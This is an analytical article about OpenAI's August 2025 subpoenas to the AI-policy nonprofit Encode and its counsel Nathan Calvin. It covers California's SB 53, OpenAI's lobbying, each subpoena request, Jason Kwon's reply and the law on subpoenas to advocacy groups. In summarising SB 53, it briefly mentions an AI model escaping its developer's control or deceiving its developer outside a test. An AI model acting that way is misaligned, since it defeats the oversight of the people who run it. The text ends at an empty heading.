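# Nathan Calvin's October 2025 thread on OpenAI's subpoena to Encode

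## The bill, the lawsuit and Encode's part in both

On 10 October 2025 Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a small AI policy nonprofit, posted a thread on X accusing OpenAI of using its court fight with Elon Musk as a pretext to intimidate critics. OpenAI had sent Calvin a subpoena that demanded, among other things, his private communications about SB 53, a California AI safety bill that Encode was backing. The thread spread fast. Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, reported that Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, responded to it by writing, "this doesn't seem great".

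The subpoena came out of the lawsuit, but some of what it asked for concerned the bill. Encode had a hand in both.

### Encode and Calvin

Sneha Revanur founded Encode in 2020, at age 15. Five years later it had three full-time employees, not including Revanur, who was still in college. In Encode's *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2024), its lawyers described it as a youth-led network of more than 1,000 volunteers in 40 countries, working on deepfakes, children's safety online, algorithmic weapons and the risks of much more powerful AI.

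Calvin, who was 29 when he posted the thread, was also Encode's vice president of state affairs, so he ran both its legal strategy and its state lobbying. His speaker biography from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center lists law and public policy degrees from Stanford, earlier jobs at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Senate Judiciary Committee, and a central role in SB 53.

### What SB 53 requires

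SB 53 had a predecessor. In 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener carried SB 1047, which would have created a state board for frontier AI and required safety protocols before a company trained a very large model. Encode co-sponsored it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Newsom then convened a working group, which published its final report in June 2025, and SB 53, which Wiener had introduced that January, became the vehicle for its recommendations. Legislative staff, in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), described the result as a "very light-touch approach". They listed Encode, under its older name of Encode Justice, as one of three sponsors, alongside Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. (In California a bill's sponsors are the outside groups that champion it. The legislator who carries it is its author.)

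The act covers only "frontier developers". The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the act's requirements fall on large frontier developers.

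The bill mostly requires frontier developers to write things down and publish them. A large developer must post a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it decides that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about that risk, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased models from theft. It must review the framework every year and explain any material change within 30 days. With each new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments and their results. Smaller frontier developers must publish a less detailed report that includes such things as the release date and intended uses.

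The bill defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping the control of its developer or user.

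Some reports go to the state and stay confidential. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, by default every three months. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours to a suitable authority if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most kinds of incident count only if someone has already been harmed. The exception is a model that deceives its developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

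The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks. When they have reasonable cause to report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act, a developer may not use a contract to stop them from telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible superior, or punish them for doing so. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

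Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for them. A company writes its own framework, and the state can penalise it for failing to publish or follow it. The act does not require models to pass a safety test before release.

Earlier versions of the bill were tougher. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, amendments removed independent audits due to start in 2030 and whistleblower protections for contractors, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million. Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, supported the bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and three other business groups, including TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless amended. OpenAI's position on the bill became part of the later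 dispute.

The Senate first passed SB 53 on 28 May 2025 and the Assembly passed it on 12 September, according to Plural's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). The roll call on LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) shows that the Senate approved the amended text on 13 September by 29 votes to 8. Newsom signed it on 29 September, effective 1 January 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025).

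### OpenAI's letter to Newsom

On 11 August 2025, while the bill was still in the legislature, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer wrote to the governor. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked California to treat a frontier developer as compliant with state requirements once it had either signed a "parallel regulatory framework", such as the EU's AI Code of Practice, or entered a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The EU code is voluntary and tied to the EU's AI Act, and CAISI tests models for capabilities that bear on national security.

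The letter does not name SB 53. OpenAI (2025) published it the next day, with a post warning that some 1,000 state bills could create a patchwork of rules. Lehane argued that no state could match the ability of federal and international bodies to carry out tests that need sensitive information and security expertise. He also argued that small companies would struggle with compliance costs, and that Chinese companies would gain if inconsistent state rules slowed their American competitors.

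Read literally, the proposal would have exempted any company that had signed either document, regardless of what it did afterward. OpenAI was well placed to benefit because, by Lehane's account, it had already committed to the federal evaluations and announced that it would sign the EU code. Such a company could have answered the attorney general by pointing to its signature, and would not have had to publish a California framework or report incidents to the state. It is unclear whether the exemption would also have covered the whistleblower rules, since Lehane wrote only of "state requirements". Calvin told Goldman that such a provision could have significantly narrowed the law's reach.

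Lehane had a fair point about duplicated paperwork. The argument about testing is weaker against SB 53, which requires companies to disclose their own assessments and does not have the state do the testing. The bill's computing threshold also already excluded most small companies.

The final law adopted a small part of the idea. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for California's incident-reporting rules, but only if its reporting standards are substantially equivalent or stricter. A developer that chooses this route must declare it, and failing to meet the federal standard then violates the California act. Signing the EU code does not exempt a developer, and one that meets a federal standard or has a federal agreement must still publish its framework and transparency reports. The act does not apply where federal law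 preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. OpenAI has since documented its risk protocols as the California act defines them, according to CIO Dive.

### Musk's suit and Encode's brief

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI predates the bill. He helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015, left its board in February 2018, and started a competitor, xAI, in March 2023. He sued OpenAI in a California court in February 2024, dropped the case that June, and filed a new one in federal court in August.

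Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers summarised Musk's account in *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). Musk says that two of his co-founders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, drew more than $44 million in donations from him by promising an organisation that would put people over profit, and then built a commercial business with Microsoft's help. The complaint had grown to 26 claims, including antitrust claims. The most important here is breach of charitable trust, which rests on the idea that Musk's gifts came with a binding condition that OpenAI stay a charity.

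That claim became urgent because OpenAI wanted to restructure. Since 2019 a nonprofit board had controlled a subsidiary that could pay investors a capped return. OpenAI now planned to turn the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit. (It completed a version of this in October 2025.) On 29 November 2024 Musk asked the court for a preliminary injunction, an order that would keep things as they were until trial.

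On 27 December, the day after OpenAI published its reasons for the new structure, Encode asked to file an amicus brief, which lets someone who is not a party to a lawsuit present an argument to the court. Encode supported only the part of Musk's motion that sought to stop the restructuring and took no position on his antitrust claims.

Encode's brief relied mainly on a point of Delaware law. The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit had a legal duty to its charitable mission, which was to develop AI safely for humanity's benefit. The directors of a public benefit corporation would have to balance that aim against investors' returns, and would owe the public no duty. Encode's lawyers also cited promises they thought a for-profit company could not keep. OpenAI's charter commits it to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general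 intelligence first. Altman had also written in 2022 that the existing structure let the board "cancel all equity if needed for safety". Finally, the lawyers argued that control over such a technology was itself a charitable asset that the nonprofit should not give up at any price.

OpenAI responded in later filings that it was not converting the nonprofit, which would survive, hold shares in the new company and be among the best-resourced charities in history. This addresses the objection about money better than the objection about control.

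Encode (2024) announced the brief with supporting statements from Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Musk's side consented to the filing, but OpenAI and Microsoft did not, and Law360 lists a separate Microsoft opposition among the case documents. The court still accepted the brief, according to *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by a pseudonymous non-lawyer who worked through the docket.

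Encode also states in the brief that no party's lawyer wrote any of it and that nobody except Encode and its counsel gave money intended to pay for preparing or submitting it. If true, that rules out Musk paying for the brief. The statement does not cover who funds Encode in general, which OpenAI later said it wanted to know.

On 4 March 2025 Gonzalez Rogers refused the injunction. She called Musk's chances on the charitable trust claim a "toss-up", which was not enough for such an unusual remedy, but offered an early trial on it. She did not cite Encode's brief. Encode had argued from the public's interest in safe AI, while she held that the public interest depended on whether Musk's donations had created a trust.

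### OpenAI's counterclaims

On 10 February 2025, while the judge was still considering that motion, Musk's lawyer sent OpenAI's board an offer from xAI and a group of investors to buy the nonprofit's assets for $97.375 billion. The board unanimously rejected it.

OpenAI (2025) responded on 9 April with counterclaims against Musk and xAI. It alleged that the bid was a sham because the letter showed no financing, the investors had not examined the business, and the price was a joking reference to a character in an Iain Banks novel. It also alleged that one of the investors, Ron Baron, had suggested on television that the aim was to get "behind the wall" at OpenAI through discovery. The counterclaims were for unfair competition and interference with OpenAI's relationships with investors, employees and customers. OpenAI asked for damages and an order to make Musk stop. The judge had already remarked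 in March that the offer undermined Musk's claim of irreparable harm.

OpenAI presented the bid as the latest step in a years-long campaign of harassment by Musk. Its list included his posts attacking the company on X, a demand for corporate records, the abandoned state lawsuit and his support in 2023 for a six-month moratorium on training AI more advanced than GPT-4. Many people with no rival company had called for the same pause. So by April 2025 OpenAI was already treating one piece of AI policy advocacy as a competitor's tactic, at least when it came from Musk. But the counterclaims do not mention Encode or accuse Musk of working through advocacy groups.

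### How a subpoena reaches an outsider

A lawsuit like this one goes through discovery, the stage at which each side gathers documents and testimony. The parties can demand these from each other and, with a third-party subpoena, from people outside the suit. A subpoena for documents includes a numbered list of requests for production, each describing one set of papers or messages to hand over.

In federal court, Rule 45 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs subpoenas. A lawyer for one of the parties can sign and issue a subpoena without asking a judge first, but it still has the force of a court order, and a person who ignores it risks being held in contempt. The lawyer must notify the other parties before serving it, and any adult outside the case may deliver it.

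The requests must be relevant to a claim or defence in the case and proportionate to its needs, and the lawyer must take reasonable steps to spare the recipient undue burden or expense. But no judge checks this in advance, so courts usually enforce these limits only when somebody objects.

A recipient can ask a judge to cancel or narrow the subpoena. It is cheaper to send the sender's lawyer a written objection, which is due within 14 days of service or by the compliance date, whichever comes first. A valid objection suspends the duty to hand over the documents. The sender must then either file a motion to compel, which asks a judge to order production, or drop the matter. Rule 45 sets no deadline for that motion, so a recipient who has objected may wait months without knowing whether the sender will file one.

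Calvin told Goldman that Encode had refused in writing to turn over any documents, because Musk does not fund it, and that OpenAI had "not said anything since".

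## The subpoena and what Calvin's thread said

In August 2025 OpenAI served separate subpoenas on Encode and Calvin. A sheriff's deputy brought the papers to Calvin's door on a Tuesday evening, as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. Al-Sibai, summarizing the San Francisco Standard's reporting in *A Strange Conspiracy Theory Is Reportedly Spreading Inside OpenAI*, writes that Calvin had been getting strange phone calls for several days before the visit, which took place in Washington, DC. Calvin told Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came*, that he was so surprised he gave the deputy a fist bump and wished him a good night.

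The exact date is uncertain. Krietzberg (2025), in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*, puts it in early August, which makes Tuesday the 5th most likely and Tuesday the 12th possible. Coverage also mentions Tuesday the 19th, but that is when a process server went to the home of Tyler Johnston, who runs another nonprofit that OpenAI subpoenaed. On either of the earlier dates, SB 53 still had at least a month left in the legislature.

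The deputy was only delivering papers in a civil lawsuit, and Kwon later said that deputies commonly do this as a part-time job. But the deputy's presence made the episode sound like a police matter, and The Verge headlined its first report *OpenAI allegedly sent police to an AI regulation advocate’s door*.

OpenAI subpoenaed Calvin as well as his employer, Encode. An organisation has to produce the documents it controls, but by subpoenaing Calvin too, OpenAI could also reach messages on his own phone and in his private email.

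### The nine requests

Kwon posted the list of requests on X in his reply to Calvin, and the blogger thezvi transcribed it in *OpenAI #15*. The blog post is scathing about OpenAI, but the text it transcribes came from an OpenAI executive. The requests refer separately to "You" and "ENCODE", which suggests that Kwon posted the version addressed to Calvin.

| Request | What OpenAI asked for | Must the document involve Musk? |
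|---|---|---|
| 1 | Documents on any part Musk played in founding Encode | Yes |
| 2 | Documents on any part Musk, Meta, Mark Zuckerberg or the Future of Life Institute (FLI) played in Encode's or Calvin's advocacy about OpenAI or the lawsuit | Yes, or one of the other three |
| 3 | Messages exchanged with any of those four about OpenAI or the lawsuit | Yes, or one of the other three |
| 4 | Documents on gifts, loans or investments from Musk, including any that people only discussed | Yes |
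| 8 | Documents on Musk's involvement in an open letter to OpenAI | Yes |
| 9 | Documents on the February 2025 offer for OpenAI's assets, or any other bid for all or part of OpenAI | No, any bid counts |
| 5 | Enough documents to show every Encode funder, with amounts and dates | No |
| 6 | All documents on OpenAI's governance or structure, and any change to it | No |
| 7 | All documents on SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI | No |

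"Musk" here includes his companies and anyone acting for him. Several requests name two such people: Jared Birchall, who runs Musk's family office, and Shivon Zilis, an executive at his company Neuralink who once sat on OpenAI's board.

Most of the requests about Musk have a recognisable link to the lawsuit, because proof that he was secretly paying OpenAI's critics would have helped the company's counterclaims. The open letter in request 8 fits the same theory. Johnston's group organised the letter, which asked for transparency about the restructuring and drew more than 10,000 signatures. Request 1 looks more speculative, since Encode existed years before Musk first sued.

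Meta is on the list because of Musk's bid to take over OpenAI. OpenAI's lawyers had learned that Musk discussed the bid with Zuckerberg, including possible financing, according to *OpenAI lawyers question Meta’s role in Elon Musk’s $97B takeover bid*, a news report from that August. They had subpoenaed Meta in June. This doesn't explain why OpenAI thought Encode would have information about Meta.

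FLI is an AI safety nonprofit, best known for the 2023 open letter calling for the moratorium that Musk supported. Requests 2 and 3 cover Encode's dealings with FLI even if Musk had nothing to do with them. Two nonprofits in the same small field might well write to each other about OpenAI, and request 3 would have covered every such message that Calvin had.

In request 5 OpenAI asked for all of Encode's funders, whether or not they had any tie to Musk. The request was a little less demanding than others because it asked for "documents sufficient to show" the funding. A list or a few records would do, as long as they covered every funder, whereas "all documents" would have meant searching every inbox. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, told the Standard that the company wanted to know whether the groups' backers "hold direct equity stakes in competitors" (quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges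 advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*). Al-Sibai's summary of the same interview extends this to Dustin Moskovitz and Pierre Omidyar, two philanthropists who had invested in Anthropic. OpenAI may have had an interest in knowing about them, but they were not its opponents in this lawsuit.

Request 6 covers everything Calvin had about how OpenAI is governed or structured. The subject was relevant because the restructuring was at the centre of Musk's case, but OpenAI already had its own governance records. Encode had material from its side of a campaign: drafts, strategy, and conversations about the restructuring with allies and anyone else who would talk to it. Some of that would have been confidential legal advice, since Calvin is a lawyer and Encode had filed a brief on the subject. He could have withheld that advice, but only after finding and describing it.

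Request 7 caused the uproar. OpenAI asked for everything "concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI", "including" documents about any Musk involvement in Encode's work on the bill. The part about Musk is only an example, so Calvin would have had to produce the same documents without it. OpenAI's lawyers could have limited request 7 the way they limited request 2, which covers documents about Encode's advocacy only if they concern the involvement of Musk, FLI, Meta or Zuckerberg.

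Calvin was running Encode's campaign for the bill, so request 7 covered most of his work on it. It would include, for example, a draft amendment from a senator's office or a text asking a student volunteer to testify. Field reports that he wondered what OpenAI would gain by learning how Encode had lobbied and whom it had spoken to. One answer is that OpenAI was lobbying on the same bill.

Neither Musk's claims nor OpenAI's counterclaims were about SB 53. The best argument for its relevance is that OpenAI could have presented the bill as part of Musk's harassment if he had secretly been driving it. That would justify asking about Musk's role, but not the rest of what the subpoena requested.

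### Encode's objection and the first press report

Encode found lawyers who would work for free, and then objected in writing. Calvin told Field that the free legal help had saved Encode thousands or tens of thousands of dollars.

Calvin told Goldman the reason was that Musk does not fund Encode. In the thread he gave a second reason, that OpenAI had no right to his private communications. The two reasons are consistent if they apply to different requests. Kwon's description suggests that they do, because he wrote that Calvin's lawyers had denied having some of the material and refused to respond on the rest.

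Kwon wrote that the two sides' lawyers had "civil and professional" exchanges, but he did not say that OpenAI answered the objection or asked a judge to overrule it. He also wrote that discovery had closed by 10 October. So it seems no judge ever decided whether Encode had to comply.

Emily Shugerman first reported the story in the San Francisco Standard in September. The passage thezvi quotes from her article describes a demand for documents about Musk's part in founding Encode and for communications involving Musk, Encode and Zuckerberg. Calvin told her that no such documents existed. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gets Conspiracy-Brained, Subpoenas Nonprofits*, a summary of her article, also describes a demand about Musk and Meta and does not mention SB 53. Readers that month could reasonably have thought that OpenAI was asking only about Musk and Zuckerberg.

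Calvin told the Standard that dealing with lawyers and reporters was "taxing for a small organization", and that if the aim had been to make Encode's work harder, it had partly succeeded.

Calvin kept quiet about request 7, which sought his SB 53 communications, until Newsom had signed the bill. He wanted attention to stay on the bill's merits, and told Goldman, "I didn't want it to become a story about Encode and OpenAI fighting." This was sensible for someone trying to pass a law, but it meant that most of the public learned of the request only when it could no longer affect the vote.

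### Lehane's statement

Calvin gave Goldman another reason for speaking up when he did. Chris Lehane, the OpenAI executive who had written to Newsom in August, had recently posted on LinkedIn that the company had "worked to improve SB 53". Lehane wrote that the final version offered "a clearer path to harmonize California's standards with federal ones", and repeated that OpenAI preferred a single federal approach to a patchwork of state laws.

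The act does contain such a path for incident reports, but it is far narrower than the exemption Lehane asked Newsom for. Whether that exemption would have improved the bill depends on what one thinks the bill was for. Calvin, who had spent months trying to keep the bill's requirements intact, found the claim absurd and wrote in the thread that he had "literally laughed out loud".

### The thread

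Calvin posted the thread eleven days after SB 53 was signed. He opened by describing the deputy who came to his door with the subpoena, then explained why he had waited to post. His main allegation was that OpenAI had asked for all his private communications about the bill, which Request 7 of the subpoena confirms.

Calvin wrote that Encode had criticised the restructuring and worked on SB 53, and that he believed OpenAI was using the Musk lawsuit as a pretext "to intimidate their critics and imply that Elon is behind all of them". The thread's evidence for this is circumstantial, consisting of how much OpenAI asked for, when it asked, and the visit to his home. A law firm that routinely asks for everything could have produced the same subpoena without anyone at OpenAI trying to frighten him.

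Calvin had also sounded less sure of the motive a month earlier. He told the Standard that OpenAI's leaders were in a "paranoid bubble", seeing "conspiracies and echoes of their enemies" where there were none. If a company sincerely suspects a conspiracy, its suspicion is not a pretext. Calvin did not try to reconcile the two explanations, though both could be true of different people at OpenAI or of different requests. The questions about Musk look like suspicion, but request 7 is harder to explain that way.

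Calvin flatly denied that Musk was involved with Encode, was behind SB 53, funded Encode or had ever spoken to anyone there. O'Leary and Kwon both complained that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding, but neither produced evidence that any of it came from Musk.

Next came a concession. OpenAI could have sent a subpoena to Encode's corporate address asking about its funders or its communications with Musk, and in fact had done so. If it had stopped there, Calvin wrote, "maybe you could argue it was in good faith". This concedes more than it needed to, because a question about Encode's funders is not limited to Musk. As worded, it seems to cover even request 5. That leaves requests 6 and 7, and the decision to pursue Calvin personally, as the heart of his complaint. (Krietzberg has OpenAI serving both subpoenas on Calvin, so the line between the corporate demand and the personal one may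 have been less neat than the thread made it.)

Calvin then wrote that OpenAI had wanted his private texts and emails with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. None of the nine requests names these groups, so his description could mislead readers about what OpenAI wrote. But requests 6 and 7 don't limit whose messages with Calvin they cover, so they would include any text he had sent a legislator about SB 53 or any email he had sent a former employee about OpenAI's board. His description is therefore a fair account of what he would have had to hand over.

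Calvin called the Musk case "an unrelated lawsuit". It was unrelated to SB 53, but Encode had filed an amicus brief in it, which Calvin did not mention anywhere in the thread. This is the most serious omission, because the brief is the obvious innocent explanation for why OpenAI's lawyers had heard of Encode, though it does not explain why they asked about the bill.

His point about timing holds up: when OpenAI served the subpoenas, the legislature was still debating the bill.

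Two of Calvin's legal claims need qualifying. He wrote that OpenAI "had no legal right to ask for this information". That was his position as a lawyer and Encode's in its objection, not a court's ruling. He also wrote that a magistrate judge had chastised OpenAI over its conduct in discovery "more broadly". That is accurate, but the dispute before the judge was about Musk's bid and Meta's role in it (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*), not about Encode.

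Calvin then turned to OpenAI's lobbying. He said that Lehane's letter would have waived all the bill's requirements for any company doing "any evaluation work with the federal government", which is a loose but recognisable summary. He also listed some of Lehane's former public relations clients, including Boeing and the Weinstein Company, and repeated a line from the New Yorker in which a former campaign colleague described intimidation as the goal. This is the weakest part of the argument, because Calvin offered no evidence that Lehane had anything to do with the subpoena, and a reputation for hardball politics is not evidence that he did.

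Calvin softened his tone toward the end of the thread. He wrote that he used OpenAI's products and got value from them, that some of its safety research was "worthy of genuine praise", and that many of its employees cared a lot about the company doing good. He said he wanted to see that side of OpenAI but instead saw it trying to scare critics into silence. He described the episode as the most stressful period of his working life.

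He finished by asking whether anyone believed this conduct fit OpenAI's nonprofit mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity. "OpenAI still has time to do better," he wrote. "I hope they do."

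## Jason Kwon's reply and whether the subpoena was routine

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied to Calvin on X the same day and posted again on 11 October. In these posts, which thezvi transcribed, Kwon called the subpoena "a routine step in litigation" and said OpenAI wanted to know who was behind Encode. He did not apologise or withdraw any of the requests.

Kwon said Musk was suing to damage OpenAI for his own financial benefit. He found it odd that Encode, a safety group, had been one of the first outsiders to file in Musk's support, and said it had not fully disclosed its funding. OpenAI therefore wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had "a commercial competitive interest adverse to OpenAI". He added that asking for "all" documents was standard, that the deputy had called ahead, and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53.

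The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* summarised Kwon's explanation as evidence preservation. That understates the demand, because OpenAI wanted Encode to hand over its files, not just keep them.

### Subpoenaing an amicus

Kwon wrote that third parties who insert themselves into a lawsuit "are subject to standard legal processes". But Rule 45 let OpenAI subpoena anyone who had relevant documents, whether or not they had filed anything. Filing an amicus brief did not make Encode a party, and OpenAI needed the same justification to subpoena it as it would have needed for a group that had filed nothing.

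Michael Page, a former litigator who had also worked at OpenAI, wrote in his own thread that nonprofits file amicus briefs "all the time" on policy questions and that it is "HIGHLY unusual" to subpoena them. He noted that Delaware's attorney general had filed one in the same case, and joked that her subpoena was presumably on its way. Page was not neutral, since he had worked with several of the subpoenaed groups on an open letter against the restructuring. Neither he nor Kwon gave figures on how often amici are subpoenaed. Kwon is right that lawyers subpoena outsiders every day, but that doesn't make it routine to question an amicus about its donors and lobbying.

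Page also argued that if OpenAI only wanted to know who had paid for Encode's effort in the case, it could have read the funding statement in the brief. This argument is slightly overstated, because the statement leaves out general donations, which also free up money for briefs.

Kwon's surprise that a safety group would side with Musk is harder to believe. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an AI researcher at MIT, replied that most people who work on AI safety were sceptical of the restructuring. Encode had also backed only one part of Musk's motion.

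### Who funds Encode

Kwon was right that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding. In August 2026, Encode's *Donate* page listed seven institutional funders, including the Heising-Simons Foundation, the Archewell Foundation, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and FLI, but gave no amounts or dates. Encode said there that it refuses money from corporations, foreign governments and executives at frontier AI companies. US charities generally don't have to publish their donors' names, so a partial list is normal.

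Ann O'Leary, the OpenAI lawyer, had already made the funding argument in September, more bluntly than Kwon. The Decoder quotes her as saying that the groups "duck, dodge, bob, and weave on who is really funding them". She suggested that their backers might own stakes in OpenAI's competitors.

This has some basis, since at least two of Encode's funders have had ties to people with a financial interest in Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. InfluenceWatch's *Encode Justice*, an entry in a directory run by a conservative research group, lists Omidyar Network among Encode's earlier funders. Omidyar Network is the philanthropic organisation of Pierre Omidyar, whom OpenAI's side had singled out as an investor in Anthropic. The other funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, gets most of its money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who led Anthropic's first large funding round. These ties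 don't show that either funder directed Encode's work, and Tallinn was paying for AI safety research years before Anthropic existed.

Encode's link to Musk runs through FLI and is much weaker. Future of Life Institute's *Encode* (2025) records a grant of $250,000 for general support, which Encode could have spent on its SB 53 campaign or anything else. FLI published the page on 1 February 2025, about five weeks after Encode filed its brief and nine days before Musk's offer for OpenAI. Musk donated $10 million to FLI in 2015 for AI safety research. If OpenAI's lawyers were looking for a link between Musk and Encode, they could have found one through FLI, which probably explains why FLI appears in requests 2 and 3.

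But Musk's ten-year-old gift to FLI is poor evidence about FLI's 2025 grant. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave FLI tokens worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so FLI hardly needed Musk's money to make a $250,000 grant. FLI's website also listed the grant six months before OpenAI served its subpoenas.

OpenAI did have one good reason to suspect that Musk had hidden allies. He had approached Zuckerberg about the bid, although neither Zuckerberg nor Meta signed the letter of intent, according to Fortune (2025). A lawyer who had just learned of that approach might reasonably wonder who else Musk had called. But that approach is not evidence of a link between Musk and Encode, and no evidence has emerged that Encode received Musk's money.

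### The legal tests

OpenAI's requests had to be relevant and proportionate. To judge proportionality, a court considers how much the material would help settle the dispute, what is at stake, each side's resources, who can get the information more easily, and whether the burden outweighs the likely benefit.

Judges do turn down requests on this ground, including OpenAI's. In February 2025, a magistrate judge in California refused to give OpenAI a "broad swath" of material from a copyright case against Meta because OpenAI's own copyright case did not need that much, according to Law360's *Judge Denies OpenAI's Bid For Discovery In Meta's IP Fight* (2025). OpenAI has also won such arguments. In another lawsuit between Musk's companies and OpenAI, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas (2026) ordered documents produced from Musk's Tesla and SpaceX email accounts, but only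 those that "relate to the claims and defenses at issue".

Outsiders to a lawsuit get extra protection. If a lawyer who subpoenas them doesn't take reasonable steps to spare them undue burden, the court must penalise the lawyer, for example by making the lawyer pay the recipient's legal fees. If a judge orders an outsider to produce documents over an objection, the judge must also protect them from significant expense.

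Advocacy groups can also invoke associational privilege, a First Amendment protection for their members, donors and internal communications. It dates to 1958, when the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from forcing the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, to hand over its membership list.

The leading case on campaign messages is *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010). Couples challenging Proposition 8, California's ban on same-sex marriage, sought the internal communications of the campaign behind it, but the federal appeals court for the western states refused to order their disclosure. Under *Perry*, a group must first show that disclosure would plausibly deter people from joining it or speaking freely within it. The side seeking the information must then show that the information is "highly relevant", a stricter standard than ordinary relevance, that the request is carefully tailored, and that the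 information is not available elsewhere. The ruling covers only private messages about strategy among a campaign's core group, not messages to outsiders.

In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that required charities to give the state attorney general the names of their largest donors. The court held that such a demand must be narrowly tailored to an important interest, and that California was collecting far more names than it needed to police fraud. It added that donors may be deterred even if the state promises to keep their names confidential. The rule covered tens of thousands of charities, so *Bonta* applies to a single subpoena only by analogy.

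### Three of the requests

Request 4, for documents about donations from Musk, would probably have survived a legal challenge. Field quotes James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, who found it "really hard" to see why even Musk's funding of nonprofits would matter to the lawsuit, given how speculative the links were. Page, though a critic of the subpoenas, disagreed. Page argued that because OpenAI had accused Musk of harassment in its counterclaims, it was entitled to relevant information from outsiders as long as its requests were narrow and well founded.

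Page has the stronger argument. In its counterclaims, OpenAI describes a "relentless" campaign against it, and a critic whom Musk was secretly paying would be another example. A group that received no such donations can also answer the subpoena quickly. Encode's best objection would have been that OpenAI could ask Musk, who was already a party to the case, but that is less persuasive if OpenAI suspected him of hiding the payments.

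The case for request 5, which covered every funder, is much weaker. OpenAI could have asked only about money from Musk or anyone acting for him, and request 4 already covered indirect gifts, so it is hard to argue that only a full list would show whether Musk was giving through an intermediary.

Request 5 also raises a serious privilege problem, because the disclosure it asked for might deter donors. Encode says on its donations page that rank-and-file employees at all the frontier AI companies, which must include OpenAI, have given it money. If any OpenAI employees had donated by August 2025, a full answer would have told OpenAI which of its own staff were paying for a campaign to regulate it, how much they gave and when.

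Request 7, for everything on SB 53, had little to do with the lawsuit apart from the question about Musk's role. Encode's internal strategy messages are also similar to what the court protected in *Perry*. Calvin's exchanges with legislators probably fall outside that protection, but OpenAI would still have had to show that they were relevant.

All of this is a prediction about a hearing that never took place. Under Rule 45, such disputes go to a court near the recipient. For Calvin, that could have been a court in Washington, DC, where judges may follow *Perry* but don't have to.

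### "All documents" and OpenAI's silence

In his second post, Kwon wrote that asking for "all" documents, as request 7 did, was standard language, and that lawyers on each side then narrow such requests through negotiation, objection and refusal. He said critics were focusing on one word and ignoring "the other hundreds" that showed what OpenAI was after.

Lawyers often start with broad requests and accept narrower ones. But the word "all" was not the main problem, since Request 4 also uses it and is narrow because it concerns only donations from Musk. OpenAI's lawyers also had a duty to avoid undue burden, so they could not leave all the narrowing to Encode's lawyers.

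Kwon's argument also depends on the two sides having negotiated. Calvin told Goldman that OpenAI had gone silent after Encode's objection, but Kwon described civil exchanges between the lawyers. Both accounts could be true if the lawyers corresponded about the subpoena but OpenAI didn't answer the formal objection. Kwon doesn't describe any offer to narrow request 7, which would have been the best evidence for his point.

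OpenAI does not appear to have filed a motion to compel against Encode or Calvin before discovery closed. Neither Calvin nor Kwon mentions one, and Kwon complained that most of OpenAI's questions "still haven't been answered". OpenAI did go to court over other subpoenas in the case. It asked a judge to order Meta to produce documents, and in September it told the court that Shivon Zilis and Jared Birchall, the two Musk associates named in Encode's subpoena, had not complied with theirs, according to MLex (2025). OpenAI may have thought it would lose a motion against Encode, or decided that Encode's files didn't justify filing one.

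### What the magistrate judge criticised

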